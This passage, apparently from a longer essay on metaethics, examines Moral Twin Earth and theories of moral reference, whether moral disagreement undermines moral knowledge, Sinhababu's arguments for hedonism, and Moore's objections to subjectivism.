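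Moore raised a similar objection to subjectivism, but this version is a problem for realists. They think at least one side in a moral dispute is mistaken, so they have to explain how two people can use "good" to refer to the same property while applying the word to very different things.

### The missionary and the islanders

In 1952 R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who arrives on an island of cannibals. The islanders use the word "good", as he does, to commend people and their actions. But he commends people who are meek and gentle, while they commend people who are bold and collect more scalps than average. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, reject the stereotypes in this story but discuss it because so many philosophers have copied its argument, which runs as follows:

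1. If "good" were mainly a description, it would mean something like "doing no murder" when the missionary used it and "productive of maximum scalps" when the islanders did.
2. The missionary and the islanders would then not be disagreeing about who is good, since each side could be right about its own subject.
3. But they are disagreeing.
4. So the meaning they share is not a description. It is the commendation.

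Hare concluded that the main function of moral words is to prescribe. The missionary and the islanders disagree the way two officers do when one orders the troops to advance and the other orders them to stay put. Neither order is true or false, but the troops can't obey both.

The first step assumes that what people refer to with a word depends on what they apply it to. Some theories of reference support this, because they require interpreting speakers *charitably*, which means choosing referents that make most of what they say true. The islanders' "good" can then hardly refer to gentleness, because nearly everything they said about it would be false. But people can misapply a word often. A prospector who calls every shiny yellow stone "gold" is often wrong about gold, rather than right about some wider class of yellow stones.

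### How a word can refer to something its users misunderstand

Richard Boyd, a naturalist and a realist, offered a theory in 1988 that allows for such mistakes. Like Railton, he thought that goodness could be a natural property even though no definition of "good" reveals this. In his view, a word refers to whatever property *causally regulates* its use. Roughly, a property does this when causal processes tend over time to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. These processes include using rough methods to recognise easy cases, passing on nearly true beliefs, and deferring to experts.

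The word "water" illustrates this. People used it for thousands of years without knowing any chemistry, and they believed many false things about water. But the stuff in rivers and wells kept affecting what they said, and their beliefs about it gradually improved, so they were talking about H2O all along. Boyd made the same point about Newtonian physicists, who were badly wrong about space and time but were still referring to mass and energy.

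The theory permits widespread error because it requires only a tendency towards the truth, and bias or self-interest can block that tendency for a long time. Boyd could therefore hold that people who once defended slavery or the divine right of kings were talking about the same moral properties as their critics, and were wrong about them. In the same way, if the same property regulates how the missionary and the islanders use "good", they do contradict each other. Boyd thought there was "a single objective property which we're all talking about", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

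This theory could help a utilitarian. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a post on a philosophy blog, considers the possibility that maximising happiness regulates people's practices of praise and blame. "Right" would then refer to maximising happiness. People who insist on keeping promises whatever the consequences would be making false claims about which acts maximise happiness, even though they would describe their view differently.

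### Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons published the best-known objection to Boyd in the early 1990s. They adapted Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H2O. People there call this liquid "water". Most philosophers agree that the word refers to XYZ on Twin Earth and to H2O on Earth. If a visitor from Earth said "Water is H2O" and her host said "Water is not H2O", they would be talking about different liquids. Boyd's theory gives the right result here, because different substances regulate the use of the two words.

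People on Moral Twin Earth use "right" and "wrong" much as we do. They usually try to do what they call "right" and give it great weight in their decisions. But maximising happiness regulates our use of "right", while conformity to certain duties regulates theirs. Suppose a visitor from Earth and her host discuss a man who could produce slightly more happiness by breaking a promise.

| Speaker | Claim about breaking the promise | What the claim amounts to on Boyd's theory | True? |
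|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor from Earth | It is right | It maximises happiness | Yes |
| Host on Moral Twin Earth | It is not right | It violates a duty | Yes |

On Boyd's theory, the two have nothing to argue about once they understand each other's words. But most people who consider the case think the two do disagree, and that learning how each planet came to use the word wouldn't end the dispute. Horgan and Timmons conclude that "right" does not get its reference the way "water" does.

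Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, call theories like Boyd's "chauvinistic" because they tie the meaning of a word too closely to how one group happens to use it. They add that the problem may also arise between people on Earth. Putnam described a deep disagreement with his colleague Robert Nozick, who thought it wrong for governments to spend money on welfare or even on public schools. Both had thought hard about the question and knew the relevant facts. If different properties regulate their uses of "wrong", Boyd would have to say that they were talking about different things. This example is less convincing than the imaginary planet, because Putnam and Nozick spoke the same language in a community whose members correct one another. Boyd could therefore say that a single property regulates the word for both of them, however far apart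 their considered views are.

Sinhababu (2018), in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, raises the problem without a second speaker. In his example, you are in hospital after a spaceship crash, and nobody yet knows which planet you came from. You are thinking about the footbridge problem, and pushing the man seems wrong to you. A nurse then tells you that your ship came from a planet where total happiness regulates moral concepts, so your reluctance must come from brain damage. Boyd could say this settles that you should push the man, and that any remaining doubt is like that of someone who has only just learned that water is H2O. But few people would decide whether to kill someone based on where their spaceship came from.

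### Would the two planets keep disagreeing?

Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, defends Boyd by asking what would happen if both planets went on thinking about morality. On Boyd's theory, people refer to goodness only if their beliefs about it tend to improve. If the planets gradually come to agree, then the same property probably regulated both words from the beginning, and Boyd can say that the visitor and her host really disagreed. If they never agree, even without bias or bad luck, then at least one planet must have started with too many false beliefs about goodness or be using unreliable methods for learning about it. Väyrynen thinks it is no longer clear in that case that the two words refer to the same thing.

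Merli adds in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* that people on Earth who became utilitarians after full reflection would already have considered the other planet's theory and rejected it. If these better-informed people judged that their twins' "right" meant something else, we should trust them over our first impression.

The first half of Väyrynen's defence works, but it makes Boyd's position depend on people eventually agreeing, and nobody has shown that they would. The second half is weaker. If the visitor and her host have talked for years and still disagree about whether to push the man off the bridge, they may doubt each other's methods. But if one tries to push him and the other holds her back, it is hard to believe that they have merely been discussing different subjects.

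### Let the word's role decide

The visitor and her host seem to disagree because "right" plays the same role in both their lives. Elliott and Isserow's *Moral Kombat* supports this with a contrasting case, in which people on another planet call an act "right" only if it involves vigorous exercise, and say that doing what is "obligatory" burns fat and builds muscle. We would conclude that they were talking about fitness, not disagreeing with us about morality.

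This suggests that what "right" refers to depends on the word's practical role, such as guiding decisions and justifying blame, and not on what causes people to apply it. If so, the word refers to the same property on both planets, and people on at least one of them have false beliefs about it.

But the role seems too thin to pick out a property. Horgan and Timmons point out that the truisms everyone accepts about moral words don't determine what those words refer to. For example, everyone can agree that a right act is not wrong and that it matters whether an act is right. Both statements could be true whether rightness consists in maximising happiness or in doing one's duty. We could add that right acts make people happier, but that would build our own moral theory into the word, and people who put duty first would again be talking about something else. A theory designed only for moral words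 would also need independent support to avoid special pleading, whereas Boyd's theory covers "gold" and "water" as well as "good".

In *Good on Twin Earth* (1997), Geoffrey Sayre-McCord accepts that moral words are special in one way, because people defer to scientists about what "water" refers to but not about what "good" refers to. They change their view of what is good when they change their moral theory. He thinks that moral words refer to the kinds of thing that are morally important, which only moral theory can identify. On this view, people on the two planets can be talking about the same thing. But a hedonist must then show that happiness is what matters before she can say that "good" refers to it, so the theory of reference can't help her show this.

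### Are some properties easier to refer to?

David Lewis's idea of *reference magnetism* is another way to explain how people who disagree could be talking about the same thing. Everything people have called "green" so far is also "grue", in the sense that Chappell used against Wildeford, but "green" refers to green, not grue. Lewis's explanation is that when people's use of a word fits several properties, the word refers to the most natural one. Green is more natural than grue, meaning that green things really resemble each other. If rightness is much more natural than its rivals, both planets' words could refer to it, even though one planet often misapplies its word.

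This reply gives realists the shared subject and the possibility of error that they want. But they need a reason to think that some moral property is natural enough to play this part. Maximising welfare is not a promising candidate, because each rate of exchange between happiness and suffering gives a slightly different property, and it is hard to see why one to one would be a more natural rate than 1.1 to one.

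Naturalness also seems to be the wrong kind of consideration. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, reports Matti Eklund's example of two communities that use "tasty" for different foods. One community happens to like foods that contain a particular chemical element, so its word refers to the more natural property. It would be absurd to conclude that this community has better taste. Clarke-Doane adds that even someone who knew everything about what words refer to could not use that knowledge to decide whether to kill one person to save five.

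Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, explains without relying on this kind of naturalness why "wrong" refers to the same thing across such cases. He combines a general theory of how to interpret thinkers with assumptions about what people ought to do. A realist can accept those assumptions, but a sceptic about moral facts has no reason to grant them.

### A dispute about how to use the word

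Plunkett and Sundell question the argument's underlying assumption that people who mean different things by their words can't be disagreeing. Suppose a council gives grants to sports clubs, and two members argue about whether chess is a sport. They agree on all the facts about chess, but one uses "sport" for any organised contest of skill, and the other only for physical contests. What each member says is true in his own sense of the word, but they still disagree about which sense the council should adopt, and the chess club's grant depends on the answer. Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*, in which people use a word in competing ways to settle, usually without saying so, how people should use it.

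The visitor and her host might likewise be disagreeing about whether "right" should stand for maximising happiness or for doing one's duty. The dispute would matter, because on both planets whatever people call "right" guides what they do. Plunkett and Sundell mainly argue that a genuine disagreement doesn't prove that the two sides mean the same thing, and the chess example supports them. They don't insist that all moral disputes are about what a word should stand for.

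For a realist, the word "should" raises the same problem again. If the visitor thinks they should use "right" in the way that produces the most happiness, and the host thinks they should use it in the way that duty requires, "should" may also refer to different things. The council members can appeal to the purpose of the grants, but the visitor and her host have no agreed purpose to appeal to. Marques (2017) argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. A hedonist has a further problem. If she is only proposing that people use "good" for happiness, she hasn't discovered what is good, and someone who rejects the proposal has made no factual mistake.

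### A clash of attitudes

The simplest explanation of the dispute is that the visitor wants the man to break his promise and the host wants him to keep it. Hare thought that moral disagreement consists of such conflicts. But a realist can say that people have moral beliefs and that these beliefs usually come with desires. Elliott and Isserow defend naturalism in roughly this way, arguing that whether two people disagree depends on their attitudes, not on whether their sentences contradict each other.

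This explains the case without any special theory of reference, and it is probably part of the truth. But it also means that the visitor and her host can have a serious moral disagreement without either being mistaken about any fact. A realist who accepts this for two planets has to explain why disputes on Earth are different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes another problem. A theory of moral language is supported partly by its ability to explain how people behave in moral disputes, but here the desires explain that behavior, and opponents of realism can appeal to the same desires.

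Merli suggests a compromise in which "morally right" might refer to a natural property, while the final "ought" that a person reaches before acting expresses a commitment rather than describing anything. The visitor and her host could then agree that breaking the promise maximises happiness and violates a duty, but still disagree about what the man ought to do, all things considered. This fits how people talk, since they sometimes ask whether it always makes sense to do what is morally right. But a utilitarian who accepts this compromise must give up hope that facts about happiness can settle how to act. The compromise also gives little help to Sinhababu's patient, who disagrees with nobody and is still trying to decide.

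### Do non-naturalists have an easier time?

Horgan and Timmons aimed their argument at naturalists. Non-naturalists such as Moore can say that "good" refers to a unique property that science can't detect, so we have no reason to expect the word to work like "water". They can then hold that people on both planets refer to this property, but that happiness regulates beliefs about it on one planet and duty does on the other.

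But the non-naturalist has to explain how anyone came to refer to goodness. Many non-naturalists think that moral properties have no effects. If so, goodness never caused anyone to say anything, so it can't have regulated the use of a word. She can't rely on charitable interpretation either. If the two planets apply "good" to very different things, interpreting each planet's speakers so that most of what they say is true will tend to give the word different referents, whether or not those referents are natural. Non-naturalists also face Clarke-Doane's question of whether to follow "ought" or "ought-twin". In his view, only non-cognitivists who treat "What ought I to do?" as the same question as "What shall I do?" escape it. But they have to explain why moral sentences behave so much like descriptions.

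A hedonist therefore has another reason to follow Sidgwick and say that happiness is the only good thing, without saying that the word "good" refers to happiness. Her neighbour who values honour can then mean the same thing by "good" as she does, but be wrong about which things are good. She still has to explain what they are both referring to. If she says it is a natural property, she has to say which one and how the word came to refer to it.

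## Can anyone know what is good while so many people disagree?

Even if there is a moral truth, and everyone who uses the word "good" is talking about the same thing, people still have to find out what is good. Ann believes that happiness is the only good. Bob, who is as clever and well informed as she is, believes that knowledge is good too. At least one of them is mistaken. Even if Ann is right, she may not be entitled to say that Bob is mistaken, because a person can guess correctly without knowing that the guess is correct.

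### Disagreeing with someone who is as likely to be right

In 2008 the philosopher Sarah McGrath argued that people's beliefs about hotly contested moral questions are not knowledge. In *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*, Cosker-Rowland (2019) quotes McGrath's starting example. You and your friend Alice plan to catch a train. You think it leaves at a quarter past the hour, and she thinks it leaves at half past. If you know that Alice used an old timetable, you can keep your view. But if, as far as you can tell, she is as likely to be right as you are, you don't know when the train leaves, even if you are right.

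McGrath concludes that you don't know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that you are. Cosker-Rowland adds that the reason must be independent of the dispute. Your memory of reading "a quarter past" doesn't entitle you to dismiss Alice, since the accuracy of that memory is in question. Similarly, Ann can't dismiss Bob on the grounds that he is wrong to value knowledge.

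This principle would be absurd if one dissenter were enough to stop others from knowing something, so McGrath allows two exceptions. A person can still know something if nearly everyone accepts it or if the experts do. For example, we can know that humans evolved from other species, although many people deny it, because biologists accept it.

McGrath thinks the second exception doesn't help in ethics, because nobody can tell who the moral experts are. We trust weather forecasters because we can compare yesterday's forecast with today's weather. To test a moral philosopher this way, we would need a list of moral facts that nobody disputes. Disagreement among philosophers makes the problem worse. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, points out that an expert is supposed to know a lot about a subject, so a disagreement that threatens the knowledge of equally qualified people also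 threatens their claim to be experts.

Jason Decker and Daniel Groll object that McGrath's demand for an undisputed test is too strict. Some people believe that the earth is less than 10,000 years old and that God planted the fossils. They reject the fossil record as a test of who is right, so by McGrath's standard nobody would know that the earth is millions of years old. Cosker-Rowland replies that when two theories are otherwise equally good, we can prefer the one that requires fewer new kinds of things, and that even believers in a young earth accept this rule. A hedonist might use this rule too, since she believes in one basic good and her opponents believe in several. But her opponents deny that the theories are otherwise equally good, because they think hedonism can't explain why friendship and contact with reality matter.

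Decker and Groll also mention the columnist Marilyn vos Savant, who published the correct answer to a probability puzzle in 1990. Many people with doctorates in mathematics wrote to say she was wrong. She almost certainly knew the answer before they gave in. But she had an argument that her critics had not answered, and about 1,000 school experiments later confirmed her answer. Hedonists have arguments too, but their critics have been answering them for more than a century, and no experiment could settle the dispute.

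A better objection is that people sometimes do have a reason to distrust the other side. *McGrath on Moral Knowledge* (King, 2011) argues that McGrath gave too little support for the claim that we have no such reason in moral disputes. According to *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014), McGrath later accepted that opponents of slavery had good reason to think themselves better placed to judge it than its defenders, because so many defenders profited from the trade. This concession is important because the abolitionists didn't need an undisputed list of moral facts to recognise a bias. But it doesn't help Ann, who has no evidence that Bob gains anything by valuing knowledge.

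Sherman also points out that treating everyone as equally reliable would require people in a minority to adopt the majority's view, not just to be humbler about their own. A 2014 poll found that a large majority of Americans thought human cloning was wrong. Someone who tentatively saw nothing wrong with it would have to become confident that it was wrong, just because so many others thought so. If Ann gave each philosopher who answered the survey question about well-being the same weight as herself, she would be roughly 13% confident in hedonism.

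McGrath's argument has a limited reach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all ethicists agree that pain is bad, and surveys have found clear majorities even on some disputed practical questions. Katia Vavova's *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (2014) adds that we have no grounds for counting people as equally reliable when we disagree with them very deeply. If a man sees nothing wrong with torturing children for fun, we have no reason to trust his moral judgement. But Vavova thinks people may have to suspend judgement on harder questions, such as what makes a life good and which theory of right action is correct. Value and Rightness are supposed to answer these questions. McGrath's argument therefore casts serious doubt on the belief that only pain is bad, while doing little to weaken the belief that pain is bad.

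### Beliefs that could easily have been false

Another argument concerns luck. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock doesn't know the time, because the same method would have misled her a minute later. Some philosophers therefore hold that knowledge must be *safe*, meaning that the person could not easily have reached a false belief by the same method. Hirvelä uses this condition in *Is It Safe to Disagree?* to explain why disagreement matters. If Ann and Bob both reached their views by thinking carefully about examples, and Bob went wrong, then perhaps Ann could easily have gone wrong too.

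The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is difficult to say what counts as the same method and what counts as "easily". If the method is "thinking carefully about examples", it has led philosophers to incompatible conclusions. If it is "thinking carefully about examples while distrusting intuitions about experience machines", mostly hedonists use it, and they largely agree. The argument is unfinished until someone explains which description is right, but it is useful for showing that disagreement can be a symptom of a bad method. A bad method can also produce beliefs that everyone shares, so even the shared belief that pain is bad might not be safe.

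### An argument that leaves only pleasure

Most philosophers who worry about moral knowledge see disagreement as a threat to hedonism along with every other moral theory. Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, tries to make it an argument for hedonism. He begins by arguing that people should give up all their moral beliefs:

1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is mistaken.
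2. Moral disagreement is widespread.
3. So moral error is widespread.
4. If error about a subject is widespread, we should keep only those beliefs about it that come from reliable processes.
5. If moral error is widespread, no process for forming moral beliefs is reliable.
6. So we should give up all our moral beliefs.

Sinhababu accepts the first four statements but thinks the fifth has a single exception, so the sixth doesn't follow. He thinks people can reliably learn that pleasure is good by attending to what their own pleasure is like, so they should keep that belief and whatever follows from it, and give up their other moral beliefs.

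The first statement assumes that moral truth is objective, so the argument is aimed at realists. To support the second, Sinhababu describes a scene near the end of the *Odyssey*. After Odysseus kills the men courting his wife, his son Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with the suitors. Characters in the poem seek revenge for all sorts of offences, but nobody thinks these deaths worth avenging, and they are a minor event in a happy ending. Sinhababu also mentions the many societies that thought it right to exterminate their neighbours.

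A realist could answer that such people were wrong about the facts, not about basic moral principles. Sinhababu has a good reply, which is that false beliefs about the facts often result from moral beliefs. People who already think that men should rule women find it easy to believe that women are less rational, and people who feel entitled to eat meat find it easy to believe that animals hardly suffer. He also doesn't need to show that any disagreement would survive in ideal conditions, because he is asking how reliable people's moral thinking is in actual conditions.

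Sinhababu argues that other people's moral errors give us reason to doubt our own moral beliefs. He has never seen his own appendix, but he assumes he has one because surgeons have found them in other people. Similarly, if people's moral beliefs are generally full of errors, he should assume that his are too. Likewise, an investor who knows how badly others predict share prices should not trust her own predictions unless she has an unusually good method.

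### Why a rare method might be reliable

Suppose 100 people answer a moral question. Forty give one answer, 35 a second and 25 a third, and at most one of these answers can be true. Then at least 60 people are wrong. If all 100 used the same method, that method led to the right answer at most 40% of the time.

Now suppose that five of the people who gave the third answer used a different method from the other 95.

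| Correct answer | Common method: correct | Rare method: correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 of 95 (42%) | 0 of 5 |
| Second | 35 of 95 (37%) | 0 of 5 |
| Third | 20 of 95 (21%) | 5 of 5 |
| None of the three | 0 of 95 | 0 of 5 |

The common method does badly whichever answer is correct. The rare method may be perfect or useless, and we can't tell which from how the 100 people split, so anyone who recommends it needs separate evidence that it works.

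Sinhababu argues that the methods most people use in ethics are like the common method. Moral intuition, whether it is a power of reason or an emotional reaction, produces most moral beliefs and so must have produced most of the errors. Philosophers often try to improve on intuition through *reflective equilibrium*, adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. But making unreliable judgements consistent doesn't make them true. Sinhababu trusts the analysis of concepts, which can show that a right act is not wrong but can't show that any particular act is right.

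This reasoning is weakest in how it decides what counts as one method. Sinhababu sorts methods broadly, as people do when they speak of eyesight or wishful thinking, so moral intuition includes both the anger of Telemachus and the judgement of someone who has studied a question for years and has nothing to gain from the answer. But people also distinguish eyesight in daylight from eyesight in fog. If careful and disinterested reflection counts as a separate method, the history of massacres is little evidence against its reliability. The much narrower disagreement among philosophers would still count against it. Sinhababu's strong reason to distrust unexamined moral reactions is therefore a weaker reason to distrust the best moral thinking.

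### Looking inward

Sinhababu recommends *phenomenal introspection*, which means attending to one's own experience to find out what it is like. A person looking at a lemon can notice that her experience of yellow is bright. In the same way, he says, a person who attends to pleasure can notice that it is good. Whenever he doubts this, he eats or drinks something pleasant and becomes convinced again.

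Sinhababu's evidence that introspection is reliable comes from ordinary beliefs about experience, such as the belief that a sound is loud. In a later essay, *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, he compares this to Galileo's use of the telescope. Because the telescope had worked for distant things on earth, Galileo had reason to trust it when it showed moons around Jupiter.

One objection is that people make mistakes about their own experience. Carlsmith mentions a person who expects to be burned and for a moment mistakes a cold sensation for a hot one. Sinhababu can accept this, because his argument requires only that introspection is generally reliable, just as eyesight is generally reliable despite optical illusions. Even Eric Schwitzgebel, a leading critic of introspection, concedes that people can tell when they are in serious pain.

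Sinhababu can also explain why some people think certain pleasures are bad. Someone brought up to feel guilty about sex may condemn the pleasure along with the act. Her condemnation comes from guilt, not from attending to what the pleasure is like, so it doesn't count against introspection.

Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is weaker than Value. Sinhababu's earlier paper concludes that we should doubt, rather than deny, that anything besides pleasure is good. His later essay says that pleasure is "probably the only good thing", but that doesn't follow from a lack of reliable evidence for other goods. Suppose we give friendship, knowledge, beauty, achievement and freedom each an independent 20% chance of being good in itself. The chance that none of them is good is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so pleasure probably wouldn't be the only good.

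Sinhababu appeals to simplicity to fill this gap. Scientists concluded that water is H2O without testing all the water in the world, and he thinks ethicists may likewise conclude that goodness is pleasure. But chemists had tested water from many places and kept getting the same result, while Sinhababu has set aside every supposed example of goodness except one.

### Which beliefs can evolution discredit?

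Hedonists can also try to discredit rival moral beliefs by explaining where they came from. In the best-known argument of this kind, Sharon Street holds that natural selection shaped people's moral attitudes because some attitudes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Charles Darwin suggested that if people lived like bees, mothers would think they had a duty to kill their fertile daughters. If moral truths are stance-independent, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the attitudes that helped people reproduce were also the true ones.

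Street directs this argument against moral realism as a whole, but Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use it selectively. They want to solve a problem Sidgwick left open. He thought it rational to pursue one's own happiness and also rational to pursue everyone's, but could not say which to choose when the two conflicted. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that natural selection would favour concern for oneself and one's family, but not equal concern for distant strangers. They conclude that evolution explains away the belief in self-interest but not the belief in universal benevolence. In their view, people must have reached that belief through reason, a general ability that also allowed them to discover advanced mathematics.

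Crisp replies that evolution wouldn't favour pure self-interest either. Ancestors who cared only about themselves would hardly have gone through childbirth and years of raising children. We should expect evolution to produce concern for relatives, which is neither selfish nor impartial. De Lazari-Radek and Singer might say that egoism is just an exaggerated form of a natural concern for oneself, but universal benevolence could likewise be an exaggerated concern for others. Crisp is right that the argument gives no reason to reject one principle and keep the other.

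He also denies that learning the origin of a belief has to weaken it. If he found out that he believes 7 + 5 = 12 because his ancestors had to share out food, he would still believe it. This example helps moral realists less than it seems to, because ancestors who added wrongly would have run out of food, so the explanation of the belief also explains why it is true. It is much harder to see how false beliefs about universal benevolence would have harmed anyone's chances of having children.

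Even if de Lazari-Radek and Singer were right, their argument would support impartiality but not hedonism. Someone who cares equally about everyone might want them all to have knowledge and friendship as well as pleasure.

Sinhababu's evolutionary argument does favour pleasure. Creatures that could not tell what they were experiencing would have formed false beliefs about their surroundings and died, so natural selection made introspection reliable. He says the belief that pleasure is good is a by-product of this reliable ability. But the belief has a simpler explanation. Animals that didn't mind being injured tended to die young, so natural selection would have given people a powerful aversion to pain whether or not pain was objectively bad. To rule this out, Sinhababu has to show that the belief comes from noticing a fact about experience rather than from the aversion.

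### Carlsmith's dilemma

Carlsmith doubts that introspection could detect such a fact. He grants that people have unusually direct knowledge of what pleasure feels like, but argues that this gives hedonists no advantage, whether or not goodness is a natural property.

Suppose first that goodness is non-natural, something beyond what science or introspection describes. If this property belonged to eating bricks instead of to pleasure, a hot bath would feel exactly as it does now, and we would be just as convinced that the feeling was good. Attending to the feeling therefore can't show whether it has the property. The success of introspection with colours and sounds is no evidence that it also makes a hedonist directly aware of non-natural goodness. If she claims this awareness anyway, her opponents could just as easily claim a power to see that Allan wronged Phoebe when he put her in the experience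 machine.

If goodness is instead a natural property, introspection might put people in contact with it, just as drinking water puts them in contact with H2O. But nobody can discover that water is H2O by drinking it. To find out whether goodness is pleasure, satisfied preference or something else, a naturalist needs a theory of what the word "good" refers to, and introspection can't supply one. Rawlette has such a theory, since she defines "good" by the way pleasure feels, but her answer then comes mostly from that definition rather than from introspection.

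Anyone who relies on introspection alone cannot escape the dilemma. Everyone in the dispute agrees that pleasure feels good, and even a person who thinks nothing is morally good can agree. Crisp describes an ascetic who believes that only self-realisation matters and judges an enjoyable experience worthless, but who need not be wrong about what the experience is like. Sinhababu's comparison with Galileo fails for the same reason. Galileo could discover Jupiter's moons with a telescope because telescopes can detect moons, but he could not have used one to find out whether the moons were sacred.

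Sinhababu, a naturalist, sees that he needs a theory of moral concepts to get from "feels good" to "is morally good". He only sketches one in his early paper because, he says, a full defence would exhaust his readers' patience. He has since developed it into a separate argument.

### Must everyone hope for the same things?

The newer argument, which Sinhababu, in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, sets out in detail, rests on the idea that morality is the same for every possible being with moral feelings:

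1. Something is good if and only if it should please all such beings.
2. Something should please a being if and only if it makes that being's pleasure accurate.
3. Something makes the pleasure of all such beings accurate if and only if it is pleasure.
4. So something is good if and only if it is pleasure.

Sinhababu thinks that feelings such as hope and horror represent the world, as sight does, and so can be accurate or inaccurate. Being delighted by a famine is inaccurate in the same way as looking at a triangle and seeing a trapezoid.

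Sinhababu then proposes that a feeling is accurate when it resembles its object, as a good portrait looks like the sitter and "vroom" sounds like a car. Sympathy is accurate when it matches what the other person feels. Hope is pleasant, so it is accurate about pleasure, and horror is unpleasant, so it is accurate about suffering. This standard is the same for humans and aliens. He argues that accuracy can't depend on what usually causes a feeling, because different things please different beings. If it did, and famines usually delighted some aliens, their delight would be accurate and they would be right to call famine good.

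The argument is valid, and a person can accept the first premise without being a hedonist, because it leaves open what should please everyone. The third premise is much harder to accept. A hiker's fear of a bear is accurate if the bear is dangerous, and it doesn't become more accurate if the bear is frightened too. Sinhababu could say that moral feelings are different because only resemblance gives every being the same standard, but other rules would also do this, such as "Hope is accurate when its object is an increase in knowledge." He prefers resemblance because it is a simple relation that already exists in nature. An error theorist can agree that morality would have to be universal and conclude that nothing in nature meets the requirement.

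Sinhababu says that his two arguments support each other. If someone objects that friendship should please everyone too, he answers that beliefs about friendship come from unreliable intuitions. If someone objects that introspection can't detect moral value, he answers that moral value is pleasure, which introspection can detect. Two arguments can legitimately support each other in this way, but then both have to succeed. If resemblance isn't what makes hope accurate, he has no answer to Carlsmith.

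### From one person's pleasure to everyone's

Introspection is also limited to a person's own experience. Sinhababu replies that if another person has an experience of yellow exactly like mine, hers must be bright too. Likewise, if my pleasure is good because of how it feels, an identical pleasure of hers must also be good.

This reply works against someone who doubts that we can know anything about other people's pleasures, but not against an egoist, who can agree that each person's pleasure is good *for that person* and still see no reason to promote anyone's but her own. Carlsmith notes that hedonism could take this form. It could even imply that at each moment a person should aim only at that moment's pleasure.

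Sinhababu considers a version of egoism in which each pleasure is accurate only about itself, and he rejects it because it isn't universal. But "everyone should pursue their own pleasure" is a rule for everyone, even though it gives people different aims, as "everyone should look after their own children" does. To exclude it, Sinhababu has to say that morality gives everyone the same aims. Many people would agree, and would add that egoism is hardly a moral view. An egoist can accept that definition of "moral" and still ask why she should care about what is moral in that sense.

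### From good experiences to the greatest total

Even if everyone's pleasure is good and everyone's pain is bad, a utilitarian still has to show that pleasures and pains in different lives add up. Nobody can learn this by introspection, because nobody experiences the total. Sinhababu acknowledges that hedonism leads to utilitarianism only with further principles about how to combine pleasures and how to act. He thinks some of these are true because of what the words mean, such as the principle that, other things being equal, an outcome with more goodness is better.

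That principle is plausible when one outcome has an extra pleasure and nothing else changes. It doesn't settle cases where some people gain and others lose, such as the earlier choice between policies A and B. A utilitarian and someone who gives priority to the worst-off person would choose differently there, even if both knew exactly how everyone felt.

Sinhababu thinks we should reject moral principles that complicate utilitarianism unless we have evidence that a reliable process produced them. By the same test, we should reject the principle that pains in different lives add up, because people came to believe it through the kind of moral reflection he distrusts. Appealing to the simplicity of adding would not help him, because comparing only the worst pain in each outcome is also simple.

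Working out which acts are right from which outcomes are good is no easier. Sinhababu asks readers to imagine the footbridge problem from the point of view of the six people in danger, none of whom yet knows whether they are the man on the bridge or one of the five on the track. Each has a one-in-six chance of dying if somebody pushes the man and a five-in-six chance otherwise, so they should all hope for the push.

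This is persuasive about what the six should hope for, but someone who believes in rights can agree and still think it wrong to push. Sinhababu admits that duties that override good consequences are conceptually possible, and says only that nobody has reliable evidence for them. On his own account, that lack of evidence is a reason to doubt such duties rather than deny them. A person on the bridge who is unsure whether she has a duty not to kill must still decide how much weight to give that possibility, and knowing what pleasure feels like won't help her decide.

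## Is what most people prefer an objective standard or subjectivism in disguise?

A person who can't tell whether to push the man off the bridge might decide to ask everyone and follow the majority. This seems more objective than relying on her own feelings, because anyone who counts the votes will get the same number. But votes record people's attitudes, so critics call the proposal subjectivism in disguise. Whether they are right depends on how the proposal uses the majority's preference.

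Suppose the 100 people in a small town vote on whether to let a factory run at night, and 60 vote in favour. The result could matter in three ways.

- *It makes the night shift right.* The shift is right because most people approve of it, and it would have been wrong if most had disapproved.
- *It shows that the night shift is right.* Whether the shift is right doesn't depend on the vote, but the larger group is more likely to have the correct answer.
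- *It settles what the town will do.* People disagree, the town needs one decision, and a vote is a fair way to reach it.

The charge of subjectivism applies only to the claim that majority approval makes the shift right. Someone who treats the vote as evidence thinks the voters can be right or wrong, and someone who treats it as a way of deciding can hold any view about morality. A vote also cannot both make something right and be evidence that it was already right. If approval made the shift right, the majority could never be mistaken, and there would be no independent fact for the vote to be evidence of.

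### "I approve of it"

G. E. Moore began his arguments against basing morality on approval in *The Objectivity of Moral Judgements*, a chapter of his *Ethics* (1912). He started with the simplest version of this view, in which "This is right" means "I have a certain feeling towards this", where the feeling might be moral approval.

Moore's first argument is that if moral judgments only reported the speaker's feelings, one act would be both right and wrong. If I call an act right and am only reporting my approval, what I say is true whenever I do approve, and so the act really is right. If someone else disapproves and calls it wrong, it really is wrong too. People clearly do have opposite feelings about the same act, so Brutus's murder of Caesar could be both right and wrong. Moore meant that particular murder, and he allowed that acts of the same kind might be right in some circumstances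 and wrong in others. He admitted that he couldn't prove that a single act is never both, but he thought it evident.

Moore's other argument, which he called fatal, is that if subjectivism were true, nobody could ever disagree about right and wrong. If Ann says the night shift is right and Bob says it isn't, each is reporting a feeling, and both reports can be true. Moore compared them to two people, one of whom says "I like sugar" and the other "I don't like sugar". Neither denies what the other has said. But Moore thought it obvious that people sometimes do deny each other's moral claims.

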